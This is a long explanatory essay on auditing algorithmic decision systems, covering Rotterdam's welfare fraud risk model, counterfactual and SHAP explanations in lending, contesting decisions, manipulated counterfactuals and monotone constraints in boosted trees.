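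Another feature stores the person's spoken language as one of 265 numerical codes. About half the people have code 0, and the city does not know what it means. People with this code were over-represented in the high-risk group, while speakers of Dutch and Turkish were under-represented. The concept of monotonicity does not apply to this feature, because the codes have no natural order.

Age had the largest effect, and by the city's measure it was almost three times as important as the next feature. Changing age alone gave average scores from 0.45 to 0.559, and younger people scored higher.

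The journalists then combined attributes into profiles, based partly on interviews with people who had been investigated. Giving everyone the attributes of a mother with money problems made them almost three times as likely to be high-risk as giving them the opposite attributes. With the attributes of a migrant mother, they were more than five times as likely, and over 26% of the records exceeded the cut-off. The journalists built these profiles from attributes they already knew raised the score, so the profiles are not a random test, but they show how far the effects add up when a person has several of these attributes.

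### Which effects were monotone

The journalists tested age at ten-year intervals, and the average score fell at every interval, so the average effect is monotone at that resolution. But a boosted-tree model's score can jump up or down between the tested ages, so the average could still rise somewhere between 30 and 40 as long as it was lower at 40 than at 30. Since age has few possible values, an auditor could make a copy of the data for every age from 18 to 67. That takes 50 copies and about 635,000 scores, which a computer can easily handle.

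The effects of relationship length and money problems are less clear. The model uses the length in days of a person's current or last relationship and the number of days they have had financial problems. Among the combinations the journalists tried, women with children, a two-year relationship and 500 days of money problems had the highest average score. If the journalists also tried longer relationships and these scored lower, the effect of relationship length is non-monotone. If two years was the longest they tried, the score may simply rise with length. Their account lists only the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring combinations, so it does not show which is the case.

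An auditor with the model file can compute exactly how each person's score varies with relationship length. The score changes only at the cut-offs in the trees, so the auditor lists every cut-off for relationship length and scores one value from each interval they create. If the cut-offs were 30, 400 and 900 days, four copies of a person's record would give the complete curve. A fixed grid such as 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 days would have no point between 100 and 1,000, where this hypothetical curve changes twice. As with capital gains, the auditor should look at individual curves as well as the average.

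### How one attribute can raise some scores and lower others

Being a woman raised the score on average, but not necessarily for everyone. The WIRED article, also available as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), explains why with a simplified decision tree. Its branches send men and women to different questions, so being male may raise the score for some people and lower it for others.

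An invented model of this kind scores women only on whether they have children and men only on whether they have passed the Dutch requirement.

| Person's other features | Score as a woman | Score as a man | Effect of being a woman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children, passed | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| Children, not passed | 0.60 | 0.58 | +0.02 |
| No children, passed | 0.42 | 0.40 | +0.02 |
| No children, not passed | 0.42 | 0.58 | −0.16 |

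With equal numbers of each kind of person, the average effect is 0.02, about the same as in Rotterdam, but one group's score rises by 0.20 and the other's falls by 0.16. A feature with two values cannot produce a dip, because each person's curve has only two points, but the direction of its effect can still differ between people. The direction also differed between patients in the model of treatments for depression, where switching treatment made no difference on average.

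The strength of such interactions in Rotterdam is less certain. On average, being a woman added 0.018 to the score for people with children and 0.022 for people without, so parenthood hardly changed the effect. But the WIRED article also describes a typical 30-year-old man who ranks 16,815th out of 30,000, where a higher number means a higher risk. Changing his gender moves him up 4,542 places. With the standard deviation of 0.15 estimated above, an increase of 0.02 would move him up only about 1,500 places, so his score probably rose by much more than the average. The comparison is rough because the journalists simulated the 30,000 scores from a mean and standard deviation supplied by the city.

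Three more changes move the same man past rank 27,000, where the top tenth begins. The article reports that having two children moves him up 2,134 places, a long relationship that has ended 3,267, and trouble paying bills 1,959. When attributes interact, the size of each step depends on the order of the changes, so these figures do not measure how much each attribute matters by itself.

An auditor can summarize the two copies better by counting the people who score lower as women than as men and then looking at what they have in common. If 30% of scores fell, an average change of 0.02 would poorly describe how the model uses gender.

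### Comments that counted the same whether good or bad

Caseworkers' judgements supplied 54 of the 315 features. Some came from comment fields, which the city converted to numbers by recording any comment as 1 and an empty field as 0. A note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a note saying the opposite. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model used their notes.

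What-if probing can measure the effect of a comment, but it cannot reveal that the model treats praise and criticism alike, because the wording is removed before the model runs. The journalists also needed the documentation and the code to find this fault. More training data would not fix it. Suppose three quarters of comments are critical, and 30% of people with critical comments break rules, compared with 10% of people who are praised. Then 25% of all people with a comment break rules. The model would correctly learn that a comment goes with more risk than the average of 21%, and would raise the score of everyone whom a caseworker had praised.

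Caseworkers' comments did not always raise a person's fraud score, although the Pulitzer Center article describes them as grounds for suspicion. Caseworkers wrote fewer comments about the attitude of people with poor Dutch, and when the journalists reflected this by leaving the field empty in a migrant worker's profile, his score rose slightly.

### Fifty-two young people

People under 27 make up 6.93% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative sample of 12,707 would contain about 880 of them. The training data contained only 52, yet being young raised the score more than anything else.

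If the true violation rate is 50%, the rate observed among 52 people can easily be off by 14 percentage points, compared with about 3 points among 880 people. The trees also combine age with other features, and dividing the 52 people by gender, parenthood and the Dutch requirement leaves six or seven in each group on average.

It is also unclear how the city chose these 52. Besides random checks, it investigated people after anonymous tips and ran themed checks on particular groups, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. If many of the 52 were investigated because of tips, their violation rate would be too high as well as imprecise.

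The shortage casts doubt on the scores of people under 27, but not on the whole age effect, since the score also fell between older age groups with far more data. The trees may have fitted chance variation among the 52 training cases under 27, or put them in the same final groups as people around 30 and given them those people's values. Neither error would necessarily produce a dip, so the curve can fall steadily with age and still be wrong for the youngest people. An auditor should therefore print the number of training cases beside each part of the curve.

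### What the scores cannot establish without outcomes

Cancer clearly should not lengthen a patient's predicted survival, but it is less clear how being a parent or speaking poor Dutch should affect a fraud score. The law requires people on welfare to report small changes in their household or income, and both groups may well make more mistakes. If they do, their higher scores could be accurate as predictions of rule-breaking, though not of fraud.

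The journalists asked the city which people in the data had broken a rule, but the city refused to tell them. Without this information, they could show that the model gave women higher scores than otherwise identical men, but not whether women broke rules more or less often than men with the same score. Even with the outcomes, they would have needed to know how the city had selected each person. If men enter the data through random checks and women through tips, women will appear riskier even if both break the rules equally often. The best evidence would come from the people the city had picked at random.

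People in the training data also score higher than the full welfare population, so the cut-off was too high. With a lower cut-off meant to match the real population, changing every record to a migrant mother made nearly half of them high-risk, up from 26% with the original cut-off. Some copies of the data contain people who hardly exist, such as people over 60 with young children, and their scores may be as unreliable as those for the 17-year-olds with doctorates.

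The results also apply to only one year's model. Versluis (2025), in *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, trained similar models on an artificial version of the data and found that small changes in the input or its weighting could substantially alter how vulnerable profiles fared. Rotterdam's earlier models, which shared about 70% of their features with the last one, may therefore have scored some groups differently.

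In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, an independent commission (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) examines which features a city should use at all. It accepts age but rejects gender, the number of children and free-text comments. It also considers boosted trees too complex to explain to the people selected. The commission says low literacy could help a city find people who need assistance with their paperwork, but opposes using it to choose whom to subject to a stressful check. The purpose also mattered for the asthma effect in the pneumonia model, which was useful to an insurer but dangerous in triage.

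### Rotterdam's response

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said that its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of features four times before it stopped using the model. The city never ran the training code's test for over-represented groups, but said it had run similar ones. *Gekleurde technologie*, by the city's audit office (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), had also warned of biased outcomes in 2021. Rotterdam later agreed that the language features were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background.

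The city at first planned a replacement. According to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an official Algorithm Register entry last changed in July 2024, the city has abandoned that plan because it could not rule out bias. The entry's English translation also states that the algorithm did not process age, although age was the model's most important feature.

### What an outside audit needs

To change one attribute for everyone, an auditor needs a model she can run and realistic records to run it on. She can learn from the source code and a list of features that the model uses gender, but not whether changing it raises or lowers the score. With only the model, she could score invented people, but she would not know which combinations of the 315 features are common or what score marks the start of the top tenth.

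Lighthouse Reports also generated artificial records with similar statistical patterns and repeated its tests on them. Changing only gender again raised women's scores. But when the journalists compared the artificial men and women without changing any records, men were slightly more likely to be rated high-risk, the reverse of the real data. The artificial records were good enough for changing one attribute but misleading for comparing groups, which requires accurate relationships between all the features. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of models for reoffending and health coverage and likewise found that anonymising or reducing individual records can greatly increase the errors in group comparisons.

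In Barcelona, by contrast, an auditor had the records but not the model. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at a public employment agency, but the software's supplier did not reveal how it matched them. Women reached the shortlist for jobs with mid-range salaries 0.786 times as often as men. Without the model, nobody could test whether the software would have ranked a woman differently if she had been listed as a man. But the auditor could see from the records that nobody aged 55 or over was in the process, which testing the software alone could not have revealed.

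According to its 2025 analysis of Amsterdam's welfare model, Lighthouse Reports designed tests that the city ran on its own computers. The city returned only totals for each group, which protected privacy without withholding the outcomes. This was slow and required trust, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Rotterdam could have run the dataset copies in the same way and released only the average scores.

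Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model than Rotterdam's. It used an explainable boosting machine, the type of additive model that Caruana recommends for hospitals, with only 15 features. In a first test on real applications, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens. The city reweighted the training data, which removed much of this gap, and tried the new model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, but each was hardly more likely to find a problem. The city shelved the model that November.

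Gender was not among the 15 features of Amsterdam's model, so setting everyone in a copy of the data to male and then to female would not have changed any score. An auditor could find the gap only by comparing real men and women, a method that understated the effect of gender in Rotterdam.

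## A rejected loan applicant: what one counterfactual shows about the model

The journalists who tested Rotterdam's model could change any record and score it again, whereas a rejected loan applicant usually gets a single explanation and cannot run the model. In the example by Günther and colleagues, the rejected applicant is 32, earns $50,000 a year, and would need $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000 to be approved.

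The explanation is accurate if the model approves the same application with a balance of $14,000. But the applicant cannot submit that application straight away. She might earn $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reach that balance at 34, but by then her age and income will also have changed.

### What the applicant is likely to assume

The applicant assumes that savings of more than $14,000 would also work, and probably that a further rise in income would do no harm and being two years older would make no difference. She may also assume that similar people get similar advice, so that a colleague in her early thirties with a similar salary and less than $5,000 in the bank would also need to save about $10,000. The explanation guarantees none of this, because it covers only two applications, her own and the suggested one.

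Barocas and colleagues argue that when a feature's effect is not monotone, counterfactual advice can mislead even people who try to follow it. Few applicants can move straight to the suggested value. Most get there in small steps, and may stop short or go too far. For example, a model might give higher scores to people who have spent two to four years in their current job than to those who have stayed five or more. It would approve an applicant with one year if she waited another year, but might reject her if she waited four.

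An applicant who increases her savings but stops short of the target can also end up with a lower score. On the savings curve from the first section, someone with 7 thousand who aims for 11.22 thousand but reaches only 9 thousand lowers her score from 0.55 to 0.48. If the score never fell as savings rose, she might still miss the threshold, but her score would be no lower than before.

The advice also depends on which outcome the bank chooses as the target. Lenders set interest rates as well as approve loans, and Barocas and colleagues point out that qualifying for a cheap loan may require very different changes from qualifying for an expensive one. An applicant who can only afford a low rate could follow the advice exactly and still be offered a loan she can't afford.

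### Stable counterfactuals

Günther and colleagues turn the three assumptions into conditions that a bank can check. The first section gave their condition for monotonicity, which for a single counterfactual means that the model still approves if the feature rises further. For the other two conditions, let x₀ be the applicant, x_C the counterfactual, f the model's score and t the approval threshold. The counterfactual is stable if the model approves every input in some box around it. The box has a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each feature:

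f(x) ≥ t whenever l < x < u

The counterfactual is stable around the input if there is a box around the applicant in which the model rejects everyone, but would approve each of them after the same change:

f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x_C − x₀)) whenever l < x < u

In the example, x_C − x₀ is an extra $10,000 in the account. Stability around the input implies stability around the counterfactual, because shifting the applicant's box up by $10,000 gives a box of approved inputs around the counterfactual.

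The closest possible counterfactual is never stable. Every point on the straight line between it and the applicant is closer to the applicant, so the model rejects all of them, and any box around the counterfactual contains some of these points. A bank that wants to give stable advice therefore has to recommend more than the minimum change. With the savings curve, it could tell the applicant with 4 thousand to raise her savings to 5 thousand instead of 4.55 thousand. The approval would then hold as long as her savings stayed between 4.55 and 5.57 thousand, but the advice would still not be monotone.

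### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave at other inputs. To measure this, they compare two sets of functions. One contains every function that gives the applicant her known score, and the other contains only those that also fit the explanation. They measure the flexibility of a set F by its Rademacher complexity:

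R_n(F) = average over random inputs and signs of [ largest value, over all g in F, of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ·g(xᵢ) ]

Here the xᵢ are n randomly drawn inputs, and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The complexity is high if, whatever the signs, some function in the set scores high at the inputs marked +1 and low at those marked −1. An explanation is informative if adding it lowers the complexity.

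They prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative when the model could be any continuous function with scores between 0 and 1. The proof starts with any function that gives the applicant her known score, and any n random inputs. The counterfactual is a single point, so a random input has zero probability of landing on it. We can therefore adjust the function so that it approves the counterfactual without changing its score at any of the n inputs. Every pattern of scores at those inputs that was possible before the explanation is still possible afterwards.

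Monotonicity at the counterfactual does not help, because it guarantees approval for balances above $14,000 only if age, income and everything else stay exactly the same. These inputs form a line, and the probability that a random input lands on it is also zero. The model could approve everyone on the line and reject everyone just beside it. (This requires at least two features, since with only one the line would cover a whole part of the range.) A guarantee that the entire model is monotone in every feature would be much stronger. The model would then have to approve everyone who does at least as well as the counterfactual on every feature, which might include many real applicants.

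A stable counterfactual, by contrast, is always informative. There is some chance that all n random inputs fall inside the approved box and have the sign −1. Without the explanation, some function could score almost zero at all these inputs, but any function that fits the explanation must score at least t at each of them.

However, an explanation can count as informative even if it rules out very little. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, the box contains 1% of applicants, and n is 1. The complexity is 0.5 without the explanation and 0.5 − 0.5 · 0.01 · 0.6 = 0.497 with it. Günther and colleagues accept that a box may be too small to be useful, and therefore want banks to tell applicants how large it is.

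The theorem also assumes that the applicant knows almost nothing about the model. If she knew it was linear, she could infer from the explanation that her balance has a positive weight, and therefore that saving more than $14,000 is safe as long as nothing else changes. A bank that uses a simple model can make its explanations much more useful by telling applicants so.

### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that banks use an "explanation card" that states the limits of its advice alongside the advice. Their example uses a decision tree trained on the South German Credit data, a set of old German loan records. The tree rejects an applicant who has no savings, and the advice on the card is to open a savings account and deposit 100 marks.

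According to the card, this works as long as the applicant saves more than 100 marks and does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or a change in the number of dependants might. Applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings get the same decision and advice.

For a decision tree, a bank can work out these limits exactly. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf, a group of cases that all get the same decision, and the questions along the path set the leaf's boundaries. The leaf containing the counterfactual is a box of approved inputs. To find the people who should get the same advice, the software shifts this box back by the suggested change and keeps the part that overlaps the applicant's leaf. The full approved region may be larger, since neighbouring leaves may also lead to approval.

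The cards can also draw attention to strange effects, such as that opening a checking account might lose someone a loan. On a second card, for a tree that predicts income from Californian census records, the suggestion is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. This holds only as long as the person's education "does not exceed a master's degree". If a doctorate reverses the prediction, the effect of education is non-monotone. But the leaf may just border another leaf with a favourable prediction, so an auditor would have to score the same person with a doctorate to find out.

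The German card does not guarantee that its advice will still work if the applicant turns 27 before she has saved the money. Günther and colleagues have not tested the cards on users, and finding such boxes is harder for models with many trees than for a single tree.

### Why a rising SHAP plot can mislead

Günther and colleagues also designed a card for SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the features:

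f(x) = average prediction + Φ₁(x) + … + Φ_d(x)

The SHAP value of feature j, Φ_j(x), is the average change in the prediction when the method adds that feature to the ones already known. The method averages over every order in which it could add the features, and fills in the unknown ones with values from other people's records. A SHAP dependence plot for age shows each person's SHAP value for age against their age.

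Suppose a doctor uses such a plot to understand a model that predicts heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and a 53-year-old has a value of about zero. The doctor will probably conclude that the younger patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53. This may be wrong, because age can also affect the SHAP values of the other features.

An invented model with two features shows how. Half the patients are 43 and half are 53, and a fifth of each group have angina (chest pain) during exercise. For patients without angina, the predicted risk is 0.10 at 43 and 0.50 at 53. For those with angina, it falls from 0.60 to 0.50:

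| Patient with angina | Age 43 | Age 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average prediction | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| SHAP value of age | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| SHAP value of angina | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Predicted risk | 0.60 | 0.50 |

For patients with angina, the SHAP value of age rises by 0.10, but the predicted risk falls by 0.10 because the SHAP value of angina falls by 0.20. For patients without angina, the SHAP value of age rises from −0.175 to +0.175. The dependence plot for age therefore rises for both groups, even though the model predicts lower risk for older patients with angina than for younger ones.

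Günther and colleagues found the same conflict in a boosted-tree model trained on real heart-disease records. Among one patient's 50 nearest neighbours, the SHAP values for age rose with age, but the patient's own prediction fell when only age changed.

In an additive model this cannot happen, because the SHAP value of age is the model's function for age, shifted so that it averages zero. Günther and colleagues also prove an approximate version. Suppose that, within some region, each feature's SHAP value varies little among people with the same value of that feature, with an average variance of at most ε. If this holds for all d features, an additive model can match the original in that region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. The guarantee weakens quickly as features are added. With 10 features and ε = 0.0001, it allows a typical error of 0.1.

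The SHAP card shows the doctor when the plot is unreliable. For each of the 50 neighbours, the software varies age and records how the prediction changes. It draws the largest and smallest changes as dotted lines around the SHAP values. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not read the plot as the effect of age. A doctor who only wants to know about one patient can plot that patient's curve instead.

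### Contesting a decision

An applicant who thinks the bank has misjudged her may not want advice on how to change. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes between seeking recourse, where she accepts the decision and tries to change her circumstances, and contesting the decision, where she tries to prove that it was wrong.

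A rejection can be wrong in two senses. It is normatively contestable if the applicant would have repaid the loan, and epistemically contestable if the bank misjudged people with her features, whose true chance of repaying is above its threshold. An epistemically correct rejection can still be normatively contestable, since a bank that accepts only people with at least a 90% chance of repaying will turn away many who would have repaid.

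Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether a surprising explanation can prove either kind of error. They trained a decision tree of unlimited depth on 80% of 1,000 German loan applications and searched for one-feature changes that would get rejected applicants approved. One applicant had asked for 1,344 marks. The tree rejected this application but would have approved it for 1,382. (The tree was a deliberately bad model. It was right about 68% of the test cases, while approving everyone would have been right about 70%.)

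If asking for more money never makes someone a better risk, the tree must be wrong about at least one of the two applications. Perhaps it should have approved the smaller loan, but it is just as possible that it should have rejected the larger one. The bank could remove the contradiction by rejecting both, without helping the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore conclude that a surprising explanation proves at most that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant. The applicant needs to know which decision is wrong, even though an auditor who wants to repair the model may not.

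They support this with an invented model that has one feature, x, between 0 and 1. An applicant's true chance of repaying is x, and the bank wants to approve everyone with a chance above 0.5. The model estimates that chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. The estimate therefore rises and then falls, and the bank approves applicants whose x is between 0.25 and 0.75.

The bank rejects an applicant with x = 0.2 but would approve her at 0.26. (Freiesleben and colleagues use 0.25, but the estimate there is exactly 0.5, which does not pass their own threshold.) She could complain that the bank treats two almost identical people differently, and she would be right that it has made an error. Her own rejection is correct, though, and the error is the approval at 0.26, where the true chance of repaying is only 26%.

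For a person with x = 0.6, the model's estimate falls as x rises, although the true chance of repaying goes up. LIME, a method that fits a straight line to the model's scores near one person, would show a slope of −2. Yet the bank rightly approves this person and everyone else between 0.5 and 0.7, so a model can get the direction of an effect wrong without causing any wrong decisions nearby.

A LIME slope is weaker evidence when the scores near a person do not follow a straight line. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a feature's slope in the wrong direction establishes an error only if the line's mean squared error is smaller than the variance in the score that the line attributes to that feature. They mention individual curves as a more direct check.

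Their argument is less convincing for rules about sufficient reasons, such as a rule that anyone with large savings and no debts should get a loan. They compare these rules with anchors, which are conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision. In their counterexample, the rule is that people with x below 0.5 should be rejected, but the person has x = 0.55, so the rule does not apply to her. If a correct rule did apply to an applicant and the bank's decision broke it, that decision would be wrong. But she could prove this from the rule and the decision alone, so the anchor would add nothing.

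These arguments all also assume that the applicant's expectations are correct. Freiesleben and colleagues note that very high incomes may come with irregular earnings, and that a lender has good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old. If the applicant's expectation is mistaken, the surprising explanation does not prove that the model is wrong.

### Evidence that could reverse a decision

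Freiesleben and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that should persuade a bank by its own standards. One is disagreement among equally good models. If 12 of 20 such models reject an applicant and 8 approve her, at least 40% of them are wrong about her, whatever the correct decision is. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the smaller share is a lower bound on the probability that a randomly chosen model gets her case wrong.

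The bound describes how the bank picks its model, not the chance that this rejection is wrong. If she should be rejected, all 12 models that rejected her are correct. Agreement among all 20 models would also be weak evidence that a decision is correct, because they could all repeat an error in their shared training data. Still, a bank that knows its decision depended on an arbitrary choice of model has good reason to review the case.

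An applicant can also contest the decision by proving that the bank recorded some of her features incorrectly, if the model approves her on the correct values. The bank may have counted a debt twice, or found a court judgment against somebody with the same name. To make this argument, she needs to see her data and be able to run the model on corrected values, and Freiesleben and colleagues recommend giving applicants both. The argument assumes that the model is right about the corrected application, but a bank can hardly deny this while it continues to use the model.

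An applicant may also have relevant evidence that the model doesn't use. For example, a student accused of cheating might present early drafts and a version history. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that decision-makers should consider such evidence, and offer a proof that basing ideal predictions on more features never increases the number of wrong decisions on average.

This proof works for a threshold of 50% but not for every threshold. Suppose a bank approves people with more than a 90% chance of repaying, and each of 100 applicants has a 95% chance. The bank approves all of them, and 5 default. New evidence then shows that 75 of them will certainly repay and the other 25 have an 80% chance. The bank now rejects those 25, of whom 20 would have repaid, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 5 to 20. A 90% threshold implies that the bank considers a default nine times as bad as turning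 away a good borrower, so by that measure it still gains. More evidence improves decisions by the bank's own standards, but it can lead the bank to reject more people who would have repaid.

### Models trained to mislead

These examples assume that the bank is not trying to deceive anyone. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows that a dishonest lender could train a model to fool an auditor who relies on counterfactuals. The auditor compares the average size of the changes that rejected men and women need to get approved, and considers the model fair if the difference is small. Slack and colleagues trained models that pass this test but let the lender make approval much easier for one group.

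The attack works because step-by-step searches, such as those of Wachter and colleagues and DiCE, can miss a much closer counterfactual. The lender first trains an accurate model together with a small change, δ, that gets rejected men approved. It then keeps δ fixed and trains the model further. Searches that start from real applications now find equally large changes for men and women, but searches that start from a man's application plus δ find much smaller ones. In one example, changing a man's age by half a year was enough to get him approved.

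Slack and colleagues tested the attack on loan and violent-crime data. Adding δ made the changes the favoured group needed 2 to 20 times smaller, with no loss of accuracy, so an accuracy test would not have raised suspicion.

Each counterfactual the auditor sees is correct, because the model really does approve the suggested application. But the auditor wrongly believes that a much smaller change would not work. An exact search would prevent this mistake. Slack and colleagues report that adding noise to the starting point, changing fewer features in the search, and using simpler models all made the searches harder to manipulate. Individual curves might reveal the trick if δ changes only age, but they might not if δ changes several features a little.

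Later work has shown that counterfactuals can be fragile even without an attack. Günther and colleagues cite findings that a small change in the applicant's data can change the explanation, and that a small deviation from the suggested values can undo the approval. Several research groups have tried to make counterfactuals more robust, for example by giving ranges of values that all lead to approval instead of a single point.

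A lender can also mislead applicants without manipulating the model. Barocas and colleagues note that it can choose which true counterfactual to send, and might pick the one that leads to its most profitable interest rate. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that the trend towards explanations people can act on invites such problems and has ethical downsides. Exact search does not prevent this, because the lender still decides which outcome to search for and which features count as changeable.

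### What people learn from single values and from ranges

VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, tested whether counterfactuals that give ranges of values help people understand a model. They showed 252 people rejected loan applications. About half saw counterfactuals with single values, such as an income of $854, and the others saw ranges, such as $412 to $1,013. The model was a random forest, and the software guaranteed that the model would approve any application whose values all fell inside the ranges.

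Participants answered 12 questions. They had to choose the change most likely to get an application approved, predict the decision on a new application, and identify the feature where a small change was most likely to get an applicant rejected. Some of the explanations were deliberately counterintuitive, and participants were told not to rely on their own assumptions.

| Average score | Single values | Ranges | Effect size (partial η²) |
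| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 | 0.47 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 | 0.20 |
| Confident predictions, out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 | 0.15 |

Partial η² is roughly the share of the variation between participants that the type of explanation accounts for, after setting aside the other factors in the experiment. All three effects are large by the usual conventions. The format of the explanation (table, text or diagram) had no clear effect on understanding, although people took about two minutes less with diagrams than with text.

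The group given single values did little better than chance. If the prediction questions had two possible answers and the questions about small changes had four, someone who guessed every time would get about 4.3 right. Of the 125 people in this group, 45 wrote that they had judged applications by how close they were to the suggested values. Closeness is a poor guide, because the model may reject an application close to the counterfactual and approve one further away. Only 14 of the 127 people given ranges mentioned closeness, while 59 had checked whether the values fell inside the ranges.

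Part of this advantage comes from the design of the test, because the questions required information that the ranges contained and the single values did not. The experiment shows that people can use this information, but not that they understand how the model behaves outside the ranges.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, asked 236 participants to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of a random forest. Each participant saw either SHAP values, a single-value counterfactual, a counterfactual with ranges, or no explanation. When participants could see the model's prediction, only those given ranges estimated the true price significantly better than those given no explanation.

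Participants then had to predict the model's output for new houses without seeing its prediction or an explanation. None of the explanations helped them do this significantly better. They had learned to use individual predictions but showed no sign of having learned how the model worked.

Röber and colleagues' results do not establish their claim that ranges are clearly superior. Ranges did better than no explanation, but the differences between the types of explanation were not significant. People shown ranges also left the estimate to the model more often than the other groups when they could see all ten features of the house, but about as often when three features were hidden. Relying more on a model helps only if its estimates are better than the person's own, as they generally were in this experiment.

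People may also like an explanation that does not help them find faults. *ACTER*, a 2024 paper, describes a method for explaining the failures of reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error. In its user study, people rated counterfactual explanations as more useful and detailed than explanations that did not suggest different actions, but the counterfactuals did not make them any better at identifying or correcting failures. VanNostrand and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used lists of how important each feature was, rather than counterfactuals. These lists helped people predict a model's behaviour but made them worse at noticing its mistakes.

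If the bank in the savings example had given the applicant a range to save, between 4.55 and 5.57 thousand, she would not have returned with 7 thousand. But a range has an upper limit even if the model is monotone, because the software has to stop the range somewhere. In the house-price experiment, every range covered a tenth of the feature's full scale, whatever the model did beyond it. Someone has to run the model just above the upper limit to find out whether a dip starts there.

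Many people notice when the advice is odd. In VanNostrand and colleagues' experiment, 69 of the 252 participants wrote that they did not understand why the explanations suggested particular values. Some called it illogical that asking for a larger loan could lead to approval, and a few suspected that the lender was "predatory" or "sketchy". The researchers point out that a bank might reasonably reject loans that are too small to be profitable. An applicant cannot tell such a policy from a fault in the model unless the bank explains why the change would help.

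## Credit lenders: monotone constraints, tests and the duty to explain

Lenders can prevent much of this odd advice by training the model with monotone constraints, which guarantee that the score can move in only one direction as a chosen feature increases. A lender might constrain missed payments, savings and income, and leave the size of the loan free.

One reason to do this is that lenders have to justify their decisions. In the United States, a lender that denies credit must tell the applicant the main reasons. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, point out that such a rule presupposes that the applicant can work out what would have to change. A reason such as "too few missed payments" would be absurd, and the lender could not defend it to a bank supervisor either. Supervisors care because banks also use predicted default rates to calculate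 how much capital they must hold.

The other reason is that people overshoot the target. If the score never falls as savings rise, an applicant who needs 4,550 in savings can come back with 7,000 and still get the loan, as long as nothing else has changed.

### How a boosted tree obeys a constraint

If no single tree's output falls as savings rise, the sum of all the trees' outputs cannot fall either, so the training software only has to enforce the monotone constraint on each tree separately.

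To grow a tree, the software takes a group of applicants and tries many ways of splitting it in two, such as savings below or above 6 thousand. It computes a value for each half and normally keeps the split that reduces the error most. A Stack Overflow answer, *how does xgboost enforce monotonicity constraints*, outlines the extra checks that LightGBM, a popular library for boosted trees, makes for constrained features. With a rising constraint on savings, they work like this:

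1. The software rejects any split on savings that would give the half with higher savings the lower value, however much that split would reduce the error.
2. When it accepts a split on savings, it takes the midpoint of the two values. This becomes a ceiling for everyone in the lower half and a floor for everyone in the upper half.
3. All groups further down the tree inherit these limits, including groups formed by splits on other features. The software rejects a split whose values would break the limits, or moves the values to the nearest limit.

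The first check is not enough without the other two. Suppose the first split gives people with low savings 0.3 and people with high savings 0.6. A later split on income might then give high earners with low savings 0.7. If one of them saved enough to cross the cut-off, her value would drop from 0.7 to 0.6. The ceiling of 0.45 on the low-savings branch prevents this.

The midpoint is stricter than it needs to be, as Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, show with a small example. In loan terms, the first split again gives 0.3 and 0.6. A second split divides the people with high savings into low earners, who get 0.5, and high earners, who get 0.8. The true value for high earners with low savings is 0.7:

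| Rule for the ceiling | Ceiling | Value they get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Midpoint of the first split | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Lowest value among people with high savings | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of people with high savings and the same income | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The third rule gets the right answer because a high earner who saves more moves to 0.8 and never to 0.5. It requires much more bookkeeping, and training can take up to twice as long. LightGBM has since added both looser rules as options.

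Early splits restrict the model most, because their limits apply to everything below them. Auguste and colleagues therefore multiply the benefit of a constrained split by 1 − γ/2ᵈ, where d is the depth in the tree and γ is set between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, a split on savings is credited with none of its benefit at the top of the tree, half one level down and three quarters at the next level. On the census records, their best method reduced the model's error by up to 1% early in training compared with the midpoint rule, and by about 0.1% at the best point.

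Constraints can also rule out every available split. The *Monotonic Constraints* documentation page for XGBoost, another popular library, warns that trees may then stay unnecessarily shallow and recommends letting the software try more cut-offs.

### Lattices and neural networks

A lattice model stores a score for each point on a coarse grid of feature values and interpolates between them. With two features, savings and income, and two grid values for each, it stores four numbers. The score never falls as savings increase if the number for high savings is at least as large as the number for low savings at both income levels. The constraint is therefore two inequalities, which the software restores after each training step. Ten features with two grid values each require 1,024 numbers, and 512 inequalities for each constrained feature, so designers usually combine several small lattices.

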